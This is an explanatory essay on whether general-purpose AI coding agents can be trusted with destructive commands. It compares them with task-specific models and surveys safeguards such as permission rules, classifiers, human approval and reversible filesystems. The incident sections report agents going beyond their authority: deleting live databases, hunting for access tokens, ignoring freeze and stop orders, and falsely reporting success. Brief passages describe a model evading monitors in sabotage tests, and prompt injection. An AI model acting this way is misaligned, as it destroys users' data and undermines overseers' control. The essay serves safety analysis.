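# Whether general-purpose language models can be trusted to delete files and run system commands, compared with models built for one task

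## How a language model comes to delete a file

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next action. Most agents in use today write and repair software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work directly on their users' computers, where they edit files, start programs and issue commands to the operating system. Some of those commands delete things, and agents have occasionally deleted things that nobody asked them to touch.

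These products use general-purpose models, which developers train to follow instructions on almost any subject, so the same model can remove a folder or explain a tax form. A task-specific model does one job with a fixed kind of input and output, such as labelling a file as malware or harmless. Destructive actions remove or overwrite data in ways that nobody can undo, or can undo only with considerable difficulty. Whether people can trust a general-purpose model with these actions, and whether a task-specific model would be safer, depends partly on what happens between the request and the deletion, which involves several pieces of software besides the model.

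### The agent loop

When a user types "free some disk space" into such an agent, the program that runs the model, called the harness, places the request inside a longer text. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that, for Codex, this text also describes the available tools, the agent's working folder, the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and the files the agent may change. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software turns into an action. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, a page for developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." A call to Codex's shell tool has fields for the command, the folder in which to run it and a time limit.

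The first tool call is probably harmless. It might be `du -sh ~/*`, which lists the size of each item in the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, settings and keys. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. If the list leads the model to a 40-gigabyte folder of files left over from building a program, it can then write a tool call to delete them. The loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can involve hundreds of calls.

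A command's output becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next step. That text has a maximum length, so in long sessions the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary can omit an instruction that the user gave early on, such as an order to leave the photographs alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found 28 in which an instruction had disappeared this way.

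The request "Free some disk space" also doesn't specify any files, so the user has left its scope open, meaning the set of actions and targets it covers. Deleting old installers, browser caches or the only backup of a phone would free space. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

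### The permission check

Suppose the model generates the command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`. The program `rm` removes files, `-r` makes it remove folders and everything in them too, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a name for a stored value, which here is the location of the build folder. The asterisk stands for every file and folder in that location except hidden ones.

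The harness checks each command against its settings before running it. Claude Code looks first for a rule that denies the command, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. As Anthropic points out, the harness enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in the user's prompt influence what the model attempts, but not what Claude Code allows.

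Where no rule applies, the permission mode determines whether a command is checked by a person, by another model or not at all. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for most edits and commands. Another mode lets a plain `rm` run without approval if the file is in the working folder. In auto mode, a second model, called an approval classifier, judges the command instead of the user. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now normally start in this mode. A mode named `bypassPermissions` runs almost everything immediately.

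A rule of this kind matches the wording of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect. Zhong and colleagues note that blocking `rm` does not block deletion, because `find -delete` or a line of Python code can also delete files. Anthropic likewise warns that a rule about a command is not a security boundary around the program it names. Claude Code has a stricter check for a few targets. Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, it prompts the user for confirmation before removing the home directory or the root, the top folder that contains everything else on the machine. The check also covers commands of the form `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because the shell turns this into `rm -rf /*` when `DIR` is empty.

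### Expansion by the shell

The shell rewrites a command before running it. According to *3.5 Shell Expansions* in GNU's manual for the widely used shell Bash, the shell first expands braces, then replaces tildes, variables, arithmetic and embedded commands with their values, splits the result into words, replaces file-name patterns with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks.

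If `BUILD_DIR` holds `/home/ana/app/build`, the shell turns `$BUILD_DIR/*` into `/home/ana/app/build/*` and then into a list of the files in that folder. The `rm` program receives only that list, not the variable or the asterisk. If the variable is empty, the path becomes `/*`, which the shell turns into a list of every top-level folder on the machine. Common versions of `rm` won't delete the root itself, but that safeguard doesn't cover the folders beneath it.

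People made this mistake in scripts long before language models wrote any. *SC2115*, a warning from the script-checking tool ShellCheck, gives the example `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` and recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which makes the command fail when the variable has no value. An agent can easily run into the same problem. Codex's shell tool, as Bolin describes it, starts new processes, and a variable set in one does not carry over to another.

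The order of expansion explains other accidents. The shell splits words after it fills in variables, so an unquoted variable that holds `/home/ana/old files` becomes two targets, `/home/ana/old` and `files`. A tilde at the start of a word stands for the home directory, but a file can also be named `~`, usually because of an earlier mistake. `rm -rf ./~` removes that file, while `rm -rf ~` removes the home directory. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes an agent removing the home directory this way.

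Symbolic links can also make a command affect more than its text suggests. A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file or folder, and a program that opens the link opens the target. Running `rm` on the link removes only the link, but `rm -rf link/*` empties the target folder, because the shell follows the link when it looks up the names. For its own file tools, Claude Code checks both the path as written and the path it leads to. A rule that allows access applies only if both paths match, while a rule that denies access applies if either does.

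### Deletion by the operating system

The operating system checks whether the account running `rm` has permission to change the folder containing each file. Local agents run under the user's own account, so the system treats their commands as if the user had typed them. According to O'Reilly's *Deleting Files Using an Empty Variable*, an attempt to delete the root directory "may not be too bad" for a regular user but destroys the system for an administrator. On a personal computer, though, a regular user's account can still delete that user's photographs or unfinished thesis, which are harder to replace than the operating system.

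The desktop trash is a folder. Moving a file there leaves its contents intact, and the user can put it back. `rm` removes the file's name from its folder, and the system marks the space as free for reuse once no other name or running program refers to the contents. Recovery software sometimes finds the contents before something else overwrites them, but often does not. A file in the trash normally takes up as much space as before, so an agent that only moved files there would not have done what the user asked in this example. The task therefore gives the agent a reason to choose the irreversible command.

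`rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model receives the same empty result whether the deletion was correct or disastrous. Unless it runs another command to check, it has no evidence of the error. Zhong and colleagues quote an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

The local account's permissions do not limit what an agent can delete on remote services. An access token is a string of characters that a remote service accepts as proof of identity. Developers often keep tokens in configuration files or variables, where programs running under their account can read them. When a command deletes a database in the cloud, the remote service checks the token and its rights, not the file permissions on the user's computer. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching variables and configuration files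 for other tokens.

### Three things called narrow

People who call for a "narrow" system instead of a general-purpose model can mean any of three things, which fail in different ways.

A classifier with fixed labels takes an input, such as a file, and returns a score for each label, such as "malware" and "harmless". It cannot write a command or choose a path. Another program determines what happens to a file whose score passes some threshold. Since a classifier can err only by giving the wrong label, its errors are comparatively easy to count. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous items it fails to flag.

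Developers can also make a small language model narrow by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of one job) to write one set of commands. Such a model might turn "show the ten largest files" into a shell command and be useless for anything else. It still composes its output piece by piece, as a large model does, and if its commands include `rm`, it can write `rm` with the wrong path. Its developers can reject any output that is not on a fixed list of commands, but that protection comes from the list rather than from the model.

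An ordinary program with no model in it can also delete files, as when a scheduled script removes temporary files older than ten days. A programmer can read the script's rule and predict what it will do with a given set of files. The script cannot interpret "free some disk space". It does only what its author wrote, even when that has effects the author didn't foresee, as in ShellCheck's example of the empty variable.

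A product's name does not always show whether it uses a general-purpose model or one built for a single task. The approval classifier in Claude Code outputs a decision to allow or block an action, but by default it runs on Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model. General-purpose models also get specialised training for the command line. OpenAI trains GPT-5.2 and its successors to propose shell commands, and Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, including the shell and the file editor.

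### Broad models and broad permissions

A model's abilities are separate from the permissions the surrounding software gives it. In Codex, for example, the user can change the permissions without changing the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the combinations. The most restrictive is a read-only setting without approvals, in which Codex can only read files. The least restrictive is full-access mode, in which Codex runs commands with all the user's permissions and without asking. Settings in between use a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, change or reach.

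| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose model** | Codex in full-access mode, able to run any command that the user could run | Codex in the read-only setting, unable to change a file |
| **Task-specific model** | A malware classifier in an antivirus program that has administrator rights and removes whatever the classifier flags | A classifier for blurred photographs in a program that can only move files from one folder to the trash |

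A product combines a model with a set of permissions, so it is easy to confuse their effects. The photograph sorter is much safer than a coding agent in full-access mode, but its small model may not be the reason, because the two also have different permissions. Codex in the read-only setting cannot delete photographs, while an antivirus program with a faulty classifier can remove part of the operating system. A fair test of the models would give both the same permissions.

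The user wanted more free space, so the agent needs permission to delete something. Settings can confine it to one folder, but Zhong and colleagues observe that a sandbox does not protect the files that remain accessible inside it. The model still chooses which of those files to delete.

### What it means to trust a system with an action

In OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the company distinguishes trust in an agent's intentions from trust that the agent is working inside enforced limits. Intentions are hard to observe, and good ones do not prevent a mistyped path. A more practical definition is that to trust a system with an action is to accept the errors that remain, given how often they happen, what they cost and how likely recovery is. As rough arithmetic:

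expected loss per action = *p* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *C*]

Here *p* is the chance that the action does harm, *r* the chance of recovery, *c* the harm from having to recover and *C* the harm from a permanent loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 deletions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. On average, it makes one wrong deletion every 100 days. If that deletion removes the build folder, the user spends ten minutes rebuilding it, but if it removes the only copy of ten years of photographs, the 9,999 correct deletions do not make up for the loss. An average is therefore of little use in judging the risk of a loss that the user could not bear even once.

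Zhong and colleagues found that, where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in their collection caused permanent partial or total loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. These figures include overwritten files and leaked secrets as well as deletions. People are also more likely to publish serious incidents than minor ones, so the share of permanent losses among all agents' mistakes is probably lower. The collection cannot be used to estimate *p*, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

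An acceptable error rate also depends on the alternative. Anthropic's engineers consider their own approval classifier, which lets some dangerous actions through, a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than reading every command carefully before approving it.

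## Five views on who or what should be allowed to delete

Most proposals for deletion by AI agents assume that an agent will sometimes try to delete the wrong thing, but they differ on how to prevent the loss. Some would withhold permission to delete, and others would ask a person to approve each deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic put more weight on careful training and on other models that check the agent's work. A group of filesystem researchers would let the mistake happen where the user can still undo it. Others would give the job to a small specialised model or to a program without a model.

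### Withholding the permission

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), a post on X, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor, which makes the agent, for relying on written instructions, and the cloud provider Railway for carrying out the deletion without any further check. Railway told Live Science that it later restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*, 2026).

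"System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane writes. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product places before the user's request. The model processes it as text and can still generate a command that the text forbids. According to the agent's account, its instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the database through Railway, so that rule, read literally, would not have covered the command. Whoever writes such rules has to anticipate every way that data could be lost.

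Crane also anticipates the reply that he should have used a better model. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which he describes as the best model the industry sold. His case shows that paying for a strong model does not guarantee that it will follow its instructions, though a single case cannot show how often such a model breaks them.

He therefore wants the systems that carry out the action to enforce the limits. An access token should permit only certain operations, on certain resources, in either the test environment or the live one. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting databases. Without that permission, the deletion would have failed whatever the model wrote. The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

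In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model had an instruction available and ignored it, which supports the premise about instructions. The same collection shows a difficulty with tight permissions. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Least privilege works best when the job involves no deletion. An agent that frees disk space needs permission to delete, which Crane would withhold from an agent that manages domains.

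### Asking a person first

The user often knows things that no rule or model has access to, such as which of two similar folders holds the finished version of a thesis. Under this proposal, the model can search, compare and suggest, but a consequential command takes effect only after a person approves it. This delay of a few seconds is minor compared with a permanent loss.

Crane's first demand of the industry is that destructive operations require "confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". He suggests typing the name of the storage volume or approving the deletion by text message or email. Some of his examples don't fully meet that condition. An agent that can call a service can often fill in its confirmation field too, including the volume's name. Approval by text message or email meets the condition as long as the agent can't access the phone or inbox that receives the request.

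Even a confirmation that only a person can give helps only if that person understands the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The person also has to stay attentive. If an agent issued 200 commands in a session and each took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take more than half an hour, and many users would presumably stop long before the end.

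Asking a person to approve only consequential actions reduces the burden on them, but something has to decide which actions are consequential. A fixed list will miss commands that its author did not think of. If a model selects the actions, the person sees only those it flags as dangerous, so the arrangement still depends on the model's judgement.

### Trained models and automated checks

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra calls model alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. Alignment here means training a model to act as its users and developers intend, which includes staying within the scope of a request. This approach could prevent harm that the author of a rule didn't foresee. A well-trained model might recognise a dangerous deletion in an unfamiliar tool and leave the data alone, or ask the user what an unclear request meant. OpenAI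 reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to take destructive actions in realistic tests of office work.

In addition to training, OpenAI uses automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools in the company's external deployment, partly to protect users and partly to find behaviour that further training could correct. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control than Sol over the reasoning it writes out before acting, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade detection. They suggest that monitoring protects better against ordinary mistakes than against a model that conceals what it is doing.

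In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic explains why it made auto mode, with its approval classifier, the default from August 2026. Permission prompts, it says, require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. Some switch the prompts off. On this view, the realistic alternative to a classifier is a tired or absent reviewer, while a classifier stays equally strict throughout a long session.

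The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic also gives the classifier information that isn't in the command. For example, before the classifier judges `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved changes to code, it receives a list of the changes the command would affect.

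Part of the case is about productivity. Agents that don't stop for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review. Those users may already have differed from the others, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in longer, less interrupted sessions.

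Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a lower standard than matching a careful reviewer. For high-stakes changes to live systems, it still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

### Confining mistakes and undoing them

Zhong and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge a command reliably before it runs. They argue that a command that builds a program may run a script supplied by a stranger, and neither the user nor the agent can tell from the command which files that script will change. Filters can't tell either, because they match only the command's wording. Users also can't write a complete set of permissions in advance, because the files an agent needs depend on the task and often become clear only as it works.

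Their alternative is to move information and control from the agent to the filesystem, the part of the operating system that organises files and carries out every change to them. The filesystem can record what a command did. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of its command and reverse a mistake. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together instead of answering repeated questions about commands that have not yet run.

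This approach covers only reversible effects. No filesystem can make a password secret again after an agent has read it, so Zhong and colleagues would block access to files that contain passwords beforehand. Restoring local files also does not cancel a request already sent over the internet, as Yan (2025) points out in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. For such cases, Yan suggests a compensating action, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent has just started. No action can compensate for deleting a database unless someone kept a copy, so Crane's demand that providers store backups apart from the data they protect is part of the same approach.

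Yan also defends the delay that reversibility adds. His system copies the working folder before any command that might change it, which added 1.8 seconds to a software installation that otherwise took 4.7 seconds. That is an increase of about 39 per cent, although the paper gives it as 14.5 per cent. Yan considers the delay minor compared with the loss of a live database.

A system that keeps copies of files also needs a way to decide when to restore them. Yan's software restores the old files if a command reports an error and discards the copy if it reports success. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success, so the loss would become permanent unless the software's list of forbidden commands had caught it. YoloFS leaves the decision to the user, who might approve a long list of changes without noticing one bad deletion.

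### Giving the job to a small model or a plain program

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) that small language models should replace large ones in many parts of an agent. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training. A small model can still be a generalist, but the paper recommends that developers fine-tune small models for particular jobs.

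"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" claims that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better, and cost less. To support the first claim, it cites published test results, including those of Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B. This eight-billion-parameter model wrote tool calls better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two much larger models that newer ones have since overtaken.

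Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents because an agent's prompts and tools restrict a large model to a small part of what it can do, so a model trained for that part alone should be sufficient. The surrounding software also expects each tool call in one exact format, and a small model trained only on that format should make fewer formatting errors. They estimate that a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on graphics processors, so a developer can correct a fault overnight.

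They also describe how a company could move its agent's tasks from a large model to small ones. The company would record the agent's calls to the large model, remove private information and sort the calls into recurring tasks. It would then fine-tune a small model for each task, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough, and repeat the process as new records arrive.

Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a larger model of the same generation would do better even at a narrow job because it understands language better. They reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference, and that agents break difficult problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. They consider it unsettled whether small models are cheaper to run, because a large provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers, which may cancel out the small model's price advantage.

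For three open-source agents, the authors estimate that specialised small models could handle 40, 60 and 70 per cent of calls. They based these figures on what each agent uses its model for, and did not test them by replacing any models. They think multi-step reasoning and the handling of unexpected errors would mostly stay with a large model. The PocketOS agent was dealing with an unexpected error, a mismatch in its login details, when it deleted the database. A general-purpose model might well have handled that error even under the division of work that the paper proposes.

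The paper's argument rests largely on cost and fit, and does not include safety from destructive actions. The most closely related point is about correct formatting, but a correctly formatted command can still be destructive. For example, `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home directory. NVIDIA also sells products in this market, and presents its Nemotron models and NeMo software as ways to build such systems.

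Developers can still make a safety case for a classifier with fixed labels, because they can count its errors, and for a plain script, because they can read its rule. But somebody has to decide beforehand what the classifier or script may delete.

NVIDIA invited criticism of the paper and promised to publish any it received. In a friendly letter from July 2025, posted on NVIDIA's correspondence page, Alexei Novikov adds that small models are also preferable because many financial institutions cannot send confidential data to an outside provider.

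Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) raised a more substantial challenge in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, which tested agents on AppWorld, a set of multi-step tasks in simulated everyday apps. No model with fewer than five billion parameters completed more than 5.9 per cent of the standard tasks when it ran the agent loop by itself. Small models did much better when a large model wrote a program for the whole task, without seeing the user's data, and the program sent them single questions as it ran. With a 27-billion-parameter model writing the programs, adding a two-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 45.8 to 61.3 per cent. The large model reached 81 per cent when it ran the loop itself and could read the data.

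Radovič and colleagues used small general-purpose models and counted completed tasks. Their results are evidence against putting a small generalist in charge of a complicated job. They didn't test the fine-tuned specialists that NVIDIA's researchers recommend or count harmful actions, so their results don't show whether a specialist would delete the wrong file less often.

Some supporters of small models would make an exception for dangerous decisions. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends them as the default for most agents but reserves larger models for the hardest cases, including "safety-critical judgment requiring nuanced understanding". Deciding whether a folder holds the only copy of someone's work could easily be one of those cases.

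### Combining the views

Most of these safeguards can work together. Claude Code applies the user's deny rules before its classifier runs, and goes back to the user when the classifier keeps blocking actions. Crane wants restricted tokens, human confirmation and separate backups. Zhong and colleagues combine limits on access with reversible changes and a final review by the user. Yan runs a small model behind a list of forbidden commands, and copies files in case something else goes wrong. He observed that small models sometimes failed to interpret a refusal and kept retrying the forbidden command, so the list had to keep blocking it.

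How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it catches the mistakes that the first one lets through. If *p* is the chance that an agent attempts a harmful deletion and *m* is the share of those attempts that a check misses, then

chance of an unblocked harmful deletion = *p* × *m*

To use invented figures, if an agent attempts one harmful action in every 1,000 actions and a check misses one in ten of those attempts, one harmful action gets through per 10,000 actions. But the miss rate, *m*, has to be measured on the mistakes this agent makes. A classifier built on a similar model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent, and then its score on a standard test would make the combination look safer than it is. A token without permission to delete avoids this problem because the service that checks it doesn't interpret the request.

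Some of the proposals do conflict. Nobody can approve every action and also leave the agent to work alone overnight. The sharpest disagreement is over what should happen to a deletion that no rule covers. Crane would stop it until a person confirms, Anthropic would let a second model decide, and Zhong and colleagues would let it proceed where the user can still reverse it. Which of these is the best default depends on several questions of fact:

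- How often do general-purpose models attempt deletions that nobody asked for? If the rate is very low and still falling, training can do most of the work that OpenAI expects of it. If the best models still do this regularly, the case for enforced limits is much stronger.
- Do task-specific models make fewer harmful mistakes than general-purpose models when both have the same job and the same permissions? NVIDIA's argument about cost could be right even if the answer is no.
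- Can an attacker steer an agent, or the model that checks it, into a deletion? Error rates from ordinary use say little about someone who can keep trying until an attack works.
- Do people notice a dangerous command when an agent asks them to approve it, and does a second model notice more of them? Anthropic's choice of default depends on the answer to both.
- Can software confine the damage and reverse it at a cost that users will accept, including damage to data on remote services? If it can, the accuracy of the model matters less, because more of its mistakes would be recoverable.

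## How deletions by AI agents have gone wrong

Anthropic attributes the dangerous actions of coding agents to four causes. An overeager agent serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something merely because it is in the way. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file or web page to draw the model away from the user's task. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

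These causes need different remedies. Training an agent to ask before it exceeds its instructions would prevent many overeager deletions, but it would do little about a command that looks harmless to both the model and the user. Whether simpler software would be safer also depends on the cause. A plain script can delete the wrong folder because of a typing error, but it won't search the user's files for a password that lets it delete more.

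### Overeager actions

On 24 April 2026, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request that deleted the volume holding the live database, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

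Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to everything in the account, the broadest level available, and concedes that Railway had not made the narrower levels obvious. Crane had written that Railway offered no narrower tokens. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists for ordinary use cover a single workspace or project, so a token for the live project could presumably still have deleted its database.

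Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site.

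Railway would have carried out the same request from a script. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent, while those made in the dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. An engineer might also have mistaken a live volume for a test volume. But an ordinary script would not have searched for a token, and few careful engineers would delete a storage volume to repair a login error.

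The agent may also have made an honest mistake. The model wrote afterwards that it had assumed the volume belonged only to the staging environment. Even if that account is accurate, nobody had asked the agent to delete a staging volume.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a different kind of overeager deletion during OpenAI's internal testing. A user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. When the agent couldn't find them, it deleted three others, and it later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the user had asked for machines 1, 2 and 3 to be deleted and the agent removed 5, 6 and 7. The blog also quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, which attributes the deletion to "overeagerness to complete the task" and a habit of treating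 anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 exceeds the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

A script given the names of three missing machines would normally have reported an error and deleted nothing, and a careful person would have asked which machines the user meant. The flexibility that makes a general-purpose model useful contributed more to this case than to any other here. Opening the closest match to a misspelled document name is helpful, but the same guess is dangerous before a deletion. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to somebody else.

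In several other cases, the agent deleted something to rebuild it. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an article from a Japanese technology site, describes an early case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times. The agent nevertheless recreated the tables of a live database as the "cleanest fix", destroying more than 1,200 records. The same article describes an agent at Amazon Web Services that had an operator's permissions and a minor bug to repair. It deleted the live environment to rebuild it, and a cost-tracking service was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions.

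Programmers often delete and rebuild things when testing software, because they can usually recreate a test environment from its instructions. They can't recreate a live database this way, since its contents came from customers. An agent that tries the same repair on a live database may therefore run commands that would have been sensible in a test environment. A person can make this error too, as can a script pointed at the wrong database, but a person is unlikely to make it right after reading eleven instructions to change nothing.

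A successful trial doesn't rule out this kind of failure. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, first tried the agent OpenClaw on a small practice inbox, where it worked as intended. In February 2026 she connected it to her real Gmail account. The agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

### Honest mistakes

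In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that Codex had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, this happened most often in full-access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review, when the model tried to redefine a variable named `HOME` and then deleted the wrong folder (quoted in Willison, 2026).

`HOME` holds the location of the user's home directory. To test a program without disturbing their own settings, a user can point `HOME` at an empty temporary folder, run the test and then delete the folder. The command `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the temporary folder as long as `HOME` still points to it. If the agent sets the value in one process and runs the deletion in another, the command removes the real home directory. In the statement, Sottiaux didn't specify which step went wrong.

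Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac when an AI agent deleted them. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he had full-access mode on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent reviewing the work filled in `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped it partway. If that record is accurate, the command named his home folder, and a person who read it before it ran would have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

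Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover every complaint. eWeek also describes a developer, Bruno Lemos, whose agent ran "destructive integration tests" on a live database. These tests check that a program works with its database, and they often empty the tables first so that each test starts from the same state. A third user, Kudish, recovered his data from backups.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported in July that OpenAI expected to publish a post-mortem within days. It also reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 sometimes looks for an alternative and takes a destructive action when it should ask the user, which complicates the label "honest mistake". OpenAI said that system prompts urging persistence make this worse. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed Codex in August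 to verify the target of a deletion first. The reported cause was still a clean-up meant for temporary folders that ran on home directories.

People have made this mistake in their own scripts for decades, as ShellCheck's warning about `$STEAMROOT` shows. A script stays fixed once a programmer corrects it, but an agent writes a new command each time, so a correct deletion today doesn't guarantee a correct one tomorrow. A flaw in one model can also affect everyone who uses it in the same week.

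Another home directory was deleted in August 2026 during a test of protections against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed by the junk that agents left in his temporary folder, so he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and delete it afterwards. Fable proposed extra code to avoid deleting files still in use, but Guillemot rejected it as too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to review the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

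Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including the home directory, and the script correctly identified them as dangerous. But the test's clean-up code used the same variable name as the test, and the variable still held the path of the home directory, so the clean-up code deleted it. Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes and a week's work. He had no daily backup, but reconstructed most of it from Git, the package manager Nix and his session logs.

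Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have caught the error, and that the switch to a weaker model contributed. This is speculation, since nobody ran the same test with both models. A human programmer could easily have written the same faulty clean-up, and it would have deleted the folder without any model involved. A careful programmer would probably have run the test on a dummy folder, or in a sandbox without access to the real home directory.

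In September 2026 a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. TechRadar reports that he told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of his files. The old copy contained 614 junctions, the Windows equivalent of symbolic links to folders, which pointed to his live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were his working files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that the deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 500 files a second, which was too fast for any user to stop it in time to save most of the data.

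The developer had a Git repository, but the deletion also destroyed the part of it that stored the files' contents. Git could still list thousands of file names but had no contents to restore. He had no copy on another machine, and Infobae points out that a repository on the same computer is not an independent backup. Zhong and colleagues note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete like any other.

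A script that empties a folder without checking for junctions would have done the same damage. A person who knew about the junctions would have removed them first, but someone who had forgotten them could have caused the same loss by deleting the folder by hand, if their tool followed junctions. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that is no longer on the site, and neither article says which permission mode the agent was using.

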